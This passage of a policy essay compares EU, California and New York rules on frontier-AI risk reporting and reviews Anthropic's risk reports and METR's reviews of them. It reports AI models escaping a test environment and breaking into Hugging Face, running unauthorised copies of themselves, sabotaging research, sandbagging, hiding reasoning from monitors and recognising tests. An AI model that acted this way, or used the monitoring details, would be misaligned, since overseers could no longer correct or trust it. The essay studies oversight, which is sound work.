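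OpenAI may be in a more awkward position. Casar (2026), citing investigators' reports, wrote to its chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July. According to the letter, OpenAI let the tests continue both times. Training like Google's could not have prevented these warnings, because software produced them automatically. The more closely AI companies monitor their systems, the more such records they will have. A company could avoid creating them only by monitoring less, which would be dangerous and hard to defend in court. Casar also complained that OpenAI had neither confirmed nor denied reports that monitoring had been disconnected during earlier tests.

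There is no sign that fear of lawsuits stopped Anthropic from writing about the intrusions. It first called them closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but later withdrew that judgement and admitted that it had relied too heavily on the models' stated beliefs. It also published the transcript of the case that worried it most and promised to say more in its next risk report. But Anthropic chose what to publish, and Casar objected that it still had not released the full logs. It is much harder to know how freely its engineers discuss such dangers among themselves.

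Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It has promised METR wide access to transcripts and will let employees share confidential information. Showing privileged documents to an outsider usually ends the privilege, so a company can't easily have both a thorough outside review and full legal protection for the same text. METR's investigators could ask Anthropic's staff whether anyone had warned of the risk, but if they published the answer, a plaintiff could read it.

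## Laws that require AI developers to write risk scenarios

A developer can more easily explain a warning to a jury if the law required it than if an engineer volunteered it. AI developers now have some duties to write such warnings. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all call for the largest developers to assess catastrophic risks, but only the European code calls for them to write out how a catastrophe could happen.

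### The European chain from risk to decision

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that offer the most advanced models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", the large-scale dangers that come with such models, but gives little detail on how. To fill this gap, the European Commission appointed independent experts to write a voluntary code, which it published in July 2025. Companies have a reason to sign because regulators will presume that a company following the code complies with the Act, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. However, under the code's objectives, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

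The part of the code that deals with catastrophes is in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. A signatory first identifies the systemic risks from its model. Four are mandatory:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control
- large-scale, sophisticated cyber attacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

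The company must also look for others, such as risks to public health or democratic processes.

Next, under Measure 2.2, the company develops "appropriate systemic risk scenarios" for each risk on its list. The measure is one sentence long, and the company decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them. The glossary adds only that a scenario is one in which the risk "might materialise". For cyber attacks, the detailed scenario described earlier, in which card payments fail for two days, would qualify, and three lines about criminals using a model to disrupt a bank probably would too.

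The company then models the risk by using its scenarios to specify the pathways to harm, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It can express these estimates as numbers or as labels such as "unlikely" and "high impact". The code requires state-of-the-art methods but, unlike the rules for chemical plants, does not set shared assumptions. Two companies could therefore reach very different estimates for the payments attack and both comply.

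Finally, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. It must already have defined tiers of risk, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must also leave a safety margin in case, for example, its tests underestimated the model. If the risk is unacceptable, the company may not release the model until it has reduced the risk.

A scenario may influence this decision less than the sequence suggests. For the four mandatory risks, the company must define its tiers by what a model can do, and it may add estimates of harm. It could write an alarming scenario, find that the model falls below its capability threshold, and release the model. It would still have to take the scenario into account, but the code doesn't specify how.

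### What the AI Office and the public can read

Before releasing a model, a signatory writes a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. The report also includes the results of the risk modelling, the company's assumptions about how people will use the model, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

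The list of the report's contents does not include the scenarios. They probably belong in the report anyway, because the company has to describe the results of its risk identification, and writing scenarios is half of that step. But a company could argue that a summary of them is enough.

The AI Office receives the report without redactions, unless a national security law requires redactions, but it does not approve models in advance. The report is due when the model goes on sale, but a company acting in good faith can send it up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim version with its main reasons. For its most capable models, the company must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it is about to release a better model.

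The public gets much less. Signatories publish only a high-level summary of results and safeguards, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. They can first remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to publish a summary if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process. CSET criticised these limits for reducing public scrutiny. The criticism is fair, because a banker who could spot a bad assumption in the payments scenario will probably never see it, and the officials who do see it may not know much about banks.

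The code's recitals give some reassurance to companies that worry about liability, by stating that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. They include no similar statement about scenarios, and the recitals would not bind an American court anyway.

### Signatories and enforcement

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code in the summer of 2025. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign any of it. Meta still has to comply with the AI Act, but it can choose how, and the Act doesn't explicitly require scenarios.

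The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year, until 2 August 2026. The AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models and order companies to correct failures, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power to demand documents may matter most for scenarios, because an official who finds too little detail in a Model Report can ask for the work behind it.

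It is unclear whether the AI Office has enough staff to use these powers. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting had wanted 100 in the office's AI safety unit, and expected the chapter to apply to between 5 and 15 companies. If 15 companies each updated one report every six months, the office would receive 30 a year. A team of 36 could read that many, but checking their accuracy would take much more work.

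Officials also depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Gao reported that Brando Benifei, one of the lawmakers who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post. The Commission has since opened a complaints channel and a confidential whistleblower channel, which give the AI Office other sources of information.

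### California's published policies and confidential summaries

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, puts more emphasis on publication. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have annual revenues above $500 million and have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyber attack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition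 excludes harm from information that people could easily have found elsewhere. A fall in the value of a company's shares doesn't count as lost property.

The attack on payment services might fall outside this definition. The criminals were directing the agent, so a developer could argue that the attack had human oversight. Two days of failed payments would cost shops and workers a great deal, but a late wage may not count as "lost property". Under the European code, the same scenario is clearly an example of a mandatory risk.

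California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework (a "frontier AI framework") describing how they approach ten subjects. These include the thresholds at which a model might pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards they apply, their use of outside assessors and how they handle risks from models they use internally. The ten subjects do not include writing scenarios. When a large developer releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say how much outsiders took part. It can do this in a system card. The law firm DWT's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts this public disclosure with the European approach of reporting to regulators.

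California has a different rule for models in internal use. A large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The office must restrict these summaries to staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain them through a public-records request. The law requires the office to review reports of safety incidents, but does not require it to review the summaries.

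The rules on redaction are better. A developer may remove material from the documents it publishes only where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the full text for five years. California's rule therefore ensures that a complete copy exists, so a redaction can be checked without a leak, which was not the case with Yellowhammer. But the rule doesn't appoint anyone to compare the two versions, so a bad redaction would probably be discovered only if the state's attorney general investigated or somebody sued.

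The exemption from public-records requests would not help a developer in such a lawsuit, because it covers only what the state holds. The law also lacks a protection like the one Congress gave to lists of dangerous roads, so a plaintiff could still ask the developer for the assessment that the summary is based on.

Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or breaks its own framework. The maximum European fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks encourages them to make vague promises, which are harder to break. A cautious lawyer would advise a developer to promise to "consider" safeguards "as appropriate". SB 53 also protects certain employees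 who report dangers, so the state can learn from them what a summary left out.

### New York's version and the federal challenge

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would rewrite it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments brought the Act close to California's law. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*).

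Much of the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats SB 53 word for word, including the definition of catastrophic risk and the rules on redaction. The differences are small, but most make the law stricter. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject. Developers send their internal-use summaries to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services every three months, or on another schedule if the office agrees. The office may share the summaries with other government bodies, which must also keep them out of public-records requests. Developers have 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days in California. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to BillTrack50.

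The new office can also make rules. This could be the most important difference, because the office might be able to specify what an assessment should contain, as the EPA did for chemical plants. It has not had the chance yet, and a developer would probably challenge a rule that went far beyond the text of the Act.

The federal government has tried to discourage such state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge those that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An order alone cannot repeal a state law. The administration would have to win in court, or Congress would have to pass a law that overrides the states. SB 53 includes a clause saying that it does not apply where federal law overrides it.

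### Scenario, policy or conclusion

| | EU code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written scenarios | Required for each identified risk | Not required | Not required |
| What the regulator receives | A full report on each model | Summaries of internal-use assessments | The same |
| What the public can read | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risk | A framework, and a summary for each new model | The same, but with a more detailed framework |
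| Highest fine | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

In the two American states, a developer can comply by stating its policy and its conclusion about risk. It could publish a framework saying it tests models for dangerous cyber abilities, and later report that it has assessed its newest model and considers the risk low. Nobody outside the company would know whether the assessment had considered an attack on a shared supplier. The company may well have written scenarios to reach its conclusion, but neither state's law requires them.

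In Europe, only companies that volunteered are committed to writing risk scenarios, and the public can't read them. European officials can read the scenarios in a Model Report and question the company's assumptions, for example that someone would see an alert on a Saturday night. American citizens can read more documents, but those documents contain fewer claims they could dispute.

### What a good internal-use report contains

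The laws are vaguest about models that a company uses internally, although these may be the most dangerous. Developers use their newest models for weeks or months before anyone outside can test them. Anthropic, for example, used its Mythos Preview model for six weeks before announcing it in April 2026. These models often have access to the company's code and training systems, and some versions lack the usual safety filters. European law covers them less clearly than the state laws do, because the EU code of practice ties a Model Report to putting a model on the market.

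*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) proposes one standard for all three sets of rules. Under this standard, developers should consider two threats: an AI system that misbehaves on its own initiative, and an employee who abuses or steals a model. For each threat, the developer's report should discuss means, motive and opportunity.

Suppose a company lets a new model write part of the code for training its successor. The company would assess means by testing whether the model could insert a flaw that reviewers would miss. It might assess motive by observing how the model behaves when it appears to be unwatched. It would assess opportunity by reporting which systems the model can reach and how well the company's monitoring works when someone tries to get around it. Delaney and colleagues expect arguments about means to weaken first,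 as models improve. Motive should matter most in the long run, but it is hard to measure because models sometimes pretend to share their developer's aims.

A company should write a new report within 14 days if something undermines its previous argument for safety, and otherwise every three months. Each report should include the strongest counterarguments to its conclusion. If the company leaves out a type of evidence, it should explain why, since readers can't otherwise tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. For example, when METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5, it explained that the model's limited abilities made some tests of sabotage unnecessary. The company should put details of how it guards against its own staff in a confidential annex for regulators, because a dishonest employee could use them.

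They also raise the possibility that a misbehaving AI system might read the report. That system could be the model a scenario describes, so developers have a reason to be careful with details of monitoring even in documents that never leave the company.

Reports written to this standard would be much better than those the laws require, but most of their required content would be evidence about a threat model. A developer could supply every test score on the list without tracing a single incident from start to finish, and so miss gaps that appear only when someone has to write down details such as who was on duty.

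Another weakness is the test for acceptable risk. Delaney and colleagues would let a company argue that its internal model adds little danger beyond that of publicly available AI systems. This is reasonable for a single company, since withholding a model does little good if criminals can rent an equivalent. But if every company measures itself against the others, the accepted level of risk can rise each year without anyone deciding that it should.

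### Developers' objections to disclosure

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) take developers' reasons for secrecy seriously and try to answer them in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* Their list of disclosures covers what internal models can do, how the company uses them, what safeguards apply and who is in charge.

Commercial secrecy is the easiest objection to answer. If a company revealed how much computing power it devotes to internal research, rivals could infer its strategy and might speed up their own work. The company could instead publish a rough figure, delay publication, or give the exact numbers only to a regulator. Disclosing security details requires more care, because a description of a monitoring system may help someone evade it. But sharing those details with a trusted outsider can improve the system. David Rein, a researcher at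 METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

The risk to a company's reputation is harder to address. Charnock and colleagues concede that a confidential report can keep bad practices out of the newspapers but may still alarm the regulator. They reply that companies benefit from finding problems early. That is true if a company intends to fix the problems, but one that has already decided to release a model next month may not see the benefit.

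The most serious objection is that companies will stop examining themselves closely if they have to publish what they find. METR has raised this concern, and the experience of Google and Meta makes it plausible. Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing high-level summaries and giving the details to regulators or to reviewers who agree to keep them confidential. This would reduce companies' fear of bad press but do little about their fear of discovery in lawsuits, so they would still have a reason to keep their self-examination shallow.

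Charnock and colleagues also argue that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their reports leave a written record that regulators can later use against them. The record should deter outright lies, which SB 53 punishes, but it is much less effective against omissions. A company that never investigated a danger can truthfully report that it knows of no evidence for it. They acknowledge that outsiders can't easily verify a report without access to the models and the systems around them.

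If a company is unwilling to disclose everything, they would prioritise four things: which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond to them, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards apply, and how many changes to its training systems a human expert reviews. The first is close to a contingency plan.

### How developers' frameworks score

Before most of these duties took effect, developers had published safety frameworks voluntarily. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of them for SaferAI, a research organisation, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework scored 0% if it did not mention the criterion and 100% if it met the highest possible standard.

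Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall came from things that at least one developer had already done.

Meta scored 41% and xAI 31% on risk modelling, the part that covers scenarios, while the other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%. Only Meta and xAI had published concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. In one of Meta's scenarios, an AI system breaks into a well-protected company network from start to finish without human help, to demand a ransom or steal the company's secrets. Meta listed the abilities a model would need to do this. xAI broke down the production of a biological or chemical weapon into five steps at which a model might help. No company published the probability or severity of its scenarios.

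The company with the highest score for risk modelling is the one that refused to sign the European code. Writing scenarios doesn't guarantee good safeguards. xAI scored only 5% for its treatment of risks, the lowest of the twelve companies. An outsider reading its framework could learn something about how a disaster might happen, but very little about what xAI would do to prevent it. Microsoft scored 28% for treating risks but 7% for identifying them.

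Cohere excluded the danger of AI systems acting autonomously or copying themselves from its framework, partly because studies of it often lacked "clear theoretical threat models". This reasoning is circular if nobody has to write such a model. The European code prevents developers from using it to exclude loss of control, because they must consider that risk whatever the state of the research.

Developers may think more about scenarios than the low scores of their frameworks suggest. Stelling and colleagues set a standard well above current practice, and they ignored system cards, research papers and everything the companies keep private. They also scored whether a commitment was present, not its quality. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, though readers can check the full published reasoning behind each score.

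The scored frameworks mostly predate SB 53, so the results can't show whether the law has improved them. Discouragingly, the separate framework that Anthropic published in December 2025 to comply with the law was less comprehensive than its existing voluntary policy, which is why Stelling and colleagues scored the voluntary one.

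## Anthropic's risk reports and what was removed from them

In a risk report, a developer applies its safety framework to its current models and sets out threat models, evidence and a conclusion about how dangerous the models are. Anthropic began publishing risk reports in October 2025, shortly before California's law took effect. By August 2026, outsiders had enough reports to see how the company's arguments and redactions were changing.

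### The pilot report on sabotage

Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the pilot report as practice for assessments that Anthropic's policy would require for more capable models. It assesses the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic was selling that summer. Anthropic (2025) defines sabotage as actions that a model takes on its own, that are "misaligned" (in conflict with Anthropic's intentions for the model), and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report excludes harm in which malicious people play a central role, so it has no misuse threat model. It treats loss of control as a narrower group of catastrophes that sabotage could lead to.

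Anthropic examined nine pathways to harm. A model helping with AI research could deliberately do poor work across many safety projects, or sabotage a single one. It could hide flaws in code for a future misaligned model to use, or poison its successors' training data. It could leak Anthropic's secrets to damage the company, copy itself to outside computers, or run an unauthorised copy of itself on the company's own computers. It could also sabotage research at another AI developer or distort decisions in a major government.

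A pathway is less than a full risk scenario because by definition it stops once sabotage has made a later catastrophe possible. This is like ending the payments story when the criminals get into the payment firm's systems, before any shop has turned a customer away. A pathway is enough to decide where to put safeguards, but a reader can't use it to check how bad the outcome would be.

Anthropic supported the conclusion with three general claims: Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, could not reliably hide its reasoning on such tasks, and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted from one conversation to the next. In one test of the second claim, called SHADE-Arena, researchers gave the model a harmless main task and a harmful side task to complete without being caught. When Opus 4 reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning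 the side task.

Anthropic then judged, for each pathway, how much reassurance came from the model's limited abilities, its apparent goals, the company's safeguards and any obstacles specific to that pathway. The claims were most reassuring about harm that would take long, careful, hidden work, and less so about harm from a single action. Anthropic was therefore least able to rule out a deliberate leak of its secrets, although this pathway was the furthest from a direct catastrophe.

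Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low, but not completely negligible". It gave no probability because it did not think anyone understood the pathways well enough to agree on one. The report covered Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, but not the newer Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which Anthropic had released before finishing the report. Those newer models showed signs of recognising when researchers were testing them, and Anthropic took this as a warning that good test results would soon be weaker evidence.

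### How METR checked the argument and the redactions

Anthropic said it removed text from the public version because the text would either directly increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. The full text went to METR, an internal group called the Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and Anthropic's technical employees more broadly. Anthropic asked METR and the internal team to comment on both the redactions and the argument.

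METR compared the two versions, as METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains. It considered four things:

- what kind of material Anthropic had removed, and how much
- whether the stated reasons for removing it were convincing
- whether the redactions struck a fair balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's
- whether any missing passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report

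The redactions were small and covered how Anthropic filters training data and trains its models, how successive models differ, and how far some of its internal research had progressed. Anthropic marked each one in the text, and METR vouched for this, so the public could be fairly confident that nothing else had been removed. METR agreed that disclosing most of the redacted details would help competitors and do little for transparency.

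One group of redactions did matter to the argument. Anthropic had withheld its evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model, and some details of how Opus 4 differed from Opus 4.1. METR thought Anthropic was right to withhold the details but recommended that it summarise them. In the final version, Anthropic disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of how much more effective computing power had gone into training Opus 4. It didn't publish the number, but readers now knew what kind of evidence was missing.

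METR also tested the reasoning. It interviewed employees, had Anthropic complete a checklist of facts the argument depended on, and asked whether anyone had blown the whistle about the report. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published review lists nine minor and three significant ones, partly because Anthropic had changed the report in the meantime.

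METR disputed some of Anthropic's evidence. Anthropic had cited how easily users could trick Opus 4 into breaking its rules as a sign that its abilities were limited, which METR considered very weak evidence. Anthropic had also argued that a scheming model would gain little by pretending to be weak, since the company would then give it less to do. METR replied that such a model might be waiting for a better opportunity. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could do some simple misaligned reasoning without writing it down, so finding none in its written reasoning was less reassuring than Anthropic assumed. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, largely because Opus 4 was not capable enough to do much with such reasoning.

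METR's most useful request was for Anthropic to identify the evidence that would change its conclusion if that evidence turned out to be wrong. Outsiders would then know what to watch for when the next model appeared.

METR's review was inherently limited because it judged a case that Anthropic had written, about pathways that Anthropic had chosen. METR might have noticed a danger that Anthropic had overlooked, but it did not start from its own list of dangers.

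### Two reports in February 2026

After releasing Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic expected its next models to come close to its threshold for automating AI research and committed to writing a sabotage report for each future frontier model. It published the first, on Claude Opus 4.6, on 11 February 2026. The report used eight pathways and again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Opus 4.6 arranges the argument differently from the pilot. It begins with what one would expect of the model, given earlier models and Anthropic's training methods. It then describes an assessment of the model's behaviour, which found no coherent dangerous goals, and argues that Opus 4.6 could not have undermined that assessment. The argument depends heavily on this last step, because good behaviour in a test is reassuring only if the model couldn't have faked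 it. Anthropic defends the step partly by citing the model's unreliability at complex tasks, so the defence will get weaker as models improve.

For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again read an unredacted version. Anthropic revised the report after seeing METR's comments, and METR reviewed the revised text, which it received on 3 March. METR found the evidence generally clear in both reviews but wanted more analysis in places. It published the two reviews together, with an appendix on how they differed, so readers can see some of the effect of outside review.

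Journalists were more interested in the finding that Opus 4.6 had knowingly given some support to efforts to develop chemical weapons during testing before release. The military news site SOFX titled its article *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), though the first sentence added that Anthropic considered the overall risk very low. As with Yellowhammer, the coverage led with the most alarming item, but Anthropic had chosen to publish its report, and it later published worse findings.

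Its first general risk report, from the same month, went beyond sabotage to assess misaligned AI, the automation of research, and people using AI to make chemical or biological weapons, which brought misuse into the series. Anthropic rated the risks from misalignment and from weapons as very low. It removed one appendix entirely and replaced its title in the table of contents with "[Appendix redacted]", so the public couldn't tell what it was about.

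METR disagreed with the section on automated research more strongly than with anything else in the series. Its reviewers saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and a draft of an internal review, and they received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic planned changes in response, and METR (2026) said it would publish another review if anything in the new public version affected its opinion.

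That finding came out in May. For more than two months before then, the public had only Anthropic's side of the argument, and during that time the company announced a more capable model, Mythos Preview. A late review can improve the next report, but it can't help anyone decide whether to trust a model that is about to be superseded. Still, METR could find the argument inadequate only because Anthropic had written it out.

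### The eight claims of August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August, is 186 pages long. It covers the period up to 15 July and includes an unreleased system called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the company's leading model at the time. Its three threat models are the same as in February.

Cyber attacks are not among the risks that Anthropic's report covers, so the attack on payment services would have no obvious place in it, although the European code makes large-scale cyber attacks a mandatory subject. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the blogger thezvi found the omission odd but accepted that there is an argument for leaving out attacks that may not be catastrophic by themselves.

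The list of sabotage pathways has also changed since the pilot. It now has eight entries and no longer includes the leak of the developer's secrets, the pathway Anthropic had been least able to rule out. Anthropic may have had a good reason to drop it, since it was also the least catastrophic.

For misalignment, Anthropic divides the danger into parts. It may already know about a form of misalignment or not. Misalignment may also be pervasive, appearing in a wide range of situations, or it may depend on a narrow context that tests could miss. For each kind, Anthropic considers three factors:

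*risk = probability that it exists × harm if it does × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent*

Adding up the results gives the total. The formula is sound, but Anthropic describes the factors in words instead of numbers, so nobody can do the multiplication. Anthropic uses the eight claims to argue that one factor or another is small. For example, it claims that known misalignment does little harm, that unknown pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the damage from most other kinds.

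Anthropic concludes that unknown pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" by combining four reasons. Experience with earlier models makes it "unlikely", experiments with deliberately bad training make it "somewhat unlikely", the training of the current models makes it "somewhat unlikely", and the latest behavioural assessment makes it "unlikely". Combining them this way is reasonable if the four reasons are independent. But Anthropic accepts that several of its claims would fail together if its first claim, that its models probably can't do complicated harmful things covertly, were false, so one mistake could remove much of the apparently independent support.

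The seventh claim is that the "threat modeling is sufficient", meaning that the eight pathways cover the important ways a misaligned model could cause a catastrophe. thezvi disagreed, arguing that Anthropic built its safeguards with those eight pathways in mind, so success against them is weak evidence about dangers nobody listed. He also objected that the section concentrates on harm an AI system causes on purpose and leaves out careless work, even though much of the damage in OpenAI's recent incidents had been incidental to what its models were trying to do. Complete scenarios might help, because following events hour by hour can reveal accidents that a list of hostile acts leaves out.

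Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests, including the intrusions it had reported two weeks earlier. It added that its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". Caution was sensible after those incidents. But if the eight claims support one rating and the company chooses another, the claims don't determine the rating, and the report doesn't define either label strictly enough for a reader to work out which is right. thezvi was inclined to call the risk "medium".

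Anthropic measured how close its models were to replacing its research staff by asking them to find the cause of problems that employees had already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of the problems. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would diagnose 85%. The company also estimated that AI had made its research significantly faster, but had not yet doubled its speed, the threshold Anthropic set for concern.

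The report is much vaguer about what would happen after that. It mentions an authoritarian government with a growing lead in technology, and AI systems with dangerous goals that take control of civilisation, but it doesn't describe how either would come about. Anthropic had no agreed estimate of how likely such outcomes were. thezvi wanted a detailed account of what might go wrong once AI systems build their successors. This may be the largest danger in the report, and it is the one for which Anthropic has published a measurement but no scenario.

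The most serious disclosure was about filters meant to stop Claude helping with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not work from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors test and rate Anthropic's models. Anthropic later searched the conversations, found no clearly concerning misuse and judged it very unlikely that the gap had increased the danger in practice. But it admitted that other undetected problems of this sort were now more likely.

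The February report had not considered those platforms, so Anthropic revised its February rating for weapons from "very low" to "low". The company's internal review had missed the omission, even though the report was long and its readers were careful. Because Anthropic had published the original rating, it had to correct it in public.

| Report | Threats assessed | Conclusion | METR's review |
|---|---|---|---|
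| Pilot, October 2025 | Sabotage by Opus 4 | Very low, not negligible | Full text; agreed |
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low, not negligible | Full text, in two versions |
| General, February 2026 | Misalignment, automated research, weapons | Misalignment very low; weapons very low, later corrected to low | Research section; found its support inadequate |
| General, August 2026 | The same three | Misalignment low; research and new weapons below the thresholds | Misalignment section, from the internal report alone |

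### The incident that Anthropic removed

Anthropic had an instance of its own model Mythos 5 check the August report's draft section on misalignment. The model was given access to internal documents, message channels and the company's code, and was asked whether the section misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew. Its review took 24 minutes. The review opened with a disclosure that a Claude model had a conflict of interest in reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and it described the section as candid and largely faithful to the record.

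Claude also made three criticisms, which Anthropic printed. It wrote that part of the section was "more reassuring than the full record supports". It noted that a method for keeping certain material out of training data had failed repeatedly and some tests had ended up in that data. It objected that Anthropic had removed an entire incident that was among the most informative about how well aligned its models were. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstract version, and that "the public record is poorer for its absence".

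Anthropic called the criticisms fair and said the first two would have been worth addressing in more detail with more time, but it still left the incident out.

This redaction differed in kind from those in the pilot, where METR had found that nearly all the missing text was technical detail of little use to the public. If Claude's description is right, the missing incident bears directly on the report's main question, whether Anthropic's models are aligned, and would clearly meet METR's test for a redaction that matters.

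Anthropic may still have had a good reason to remove the account of the incident, which could have exposed a customer or a security measure, or helped someone to repeat it. But these are mostly reasons to remove names and methods, as RAND did in its Robot Insurgency report. Anthropic could have stated what kind of task the model was doing, what it did that nobody wanted and how serious the consequences were. If even that was too dangerous to publish, an independent reader could have confirmed that it was.

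Claude's judgement should carry little weight, because Anthropic trained the reviewer, chose what to ask it and decided whether to publish the answer, and a model with bad intentions might also write a calm and sensible review. The review is valuable mainly because the public learned from it that an important incident was missing, and that the decision to raise the misalignment rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. A report written to present one agreed conclusion would probably have left out that disagreement.

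Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees help choose the company's directors, can demand an outside review of a risk report. It had not done so when the August report came out. thezvi wrote that in the Trust's place he would "at minimum" demand one next time.

METR later reviewed the misalignment section under an arrangement with Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the internal version of the report and considered their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments. This is helpful to know, but it concerns how Anthropic treated METR's text, not whether it treated its own readers fairly. It is also strange that an AI model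 could search the company's messages and code for omissions while the human reviewers had only the report. METR expects different terms in future.

METR has used better wording elsewhere. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of AI agents running without authorisation inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The report states at the top that, except where it notes otherwise, the companies had no further redacted information that was important to its conclusions. A developer can include a sentence like this without revealing any secrets, and it lets readers who can't see the missing text know whether it would have changed the result.

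### Two hundred possible leaks

Anthropic's rules require it to give the unredacted report to at least 200 employees. Any of them could pass it to a journalist, so the company accepts some risk of a leak.

Suppose that each reader has a 0.1% chance of leaking the report in a given year, and that the readers act independently. The chance that a particular reader doesn't leak it is 0.999, and the chance that none of the 200 does is 0.999 multiplied by itself 200 times. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

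1 − 0.999²⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

At 0.5% per reader, the yearly chance of a leak rises to about 63%. To keep it below 5%, Anthropic would need each reader's chance of leaking to be below about 1 in 3,900 a year. Even at 0.1% per reader per year, the chance of a leak over four years is about 55%. The percentages for individual readers are invented, and nobody outside the company has the figures to replace them. But the calculation shows that a group of 200 trustworthy people is much less secure than any one of them.

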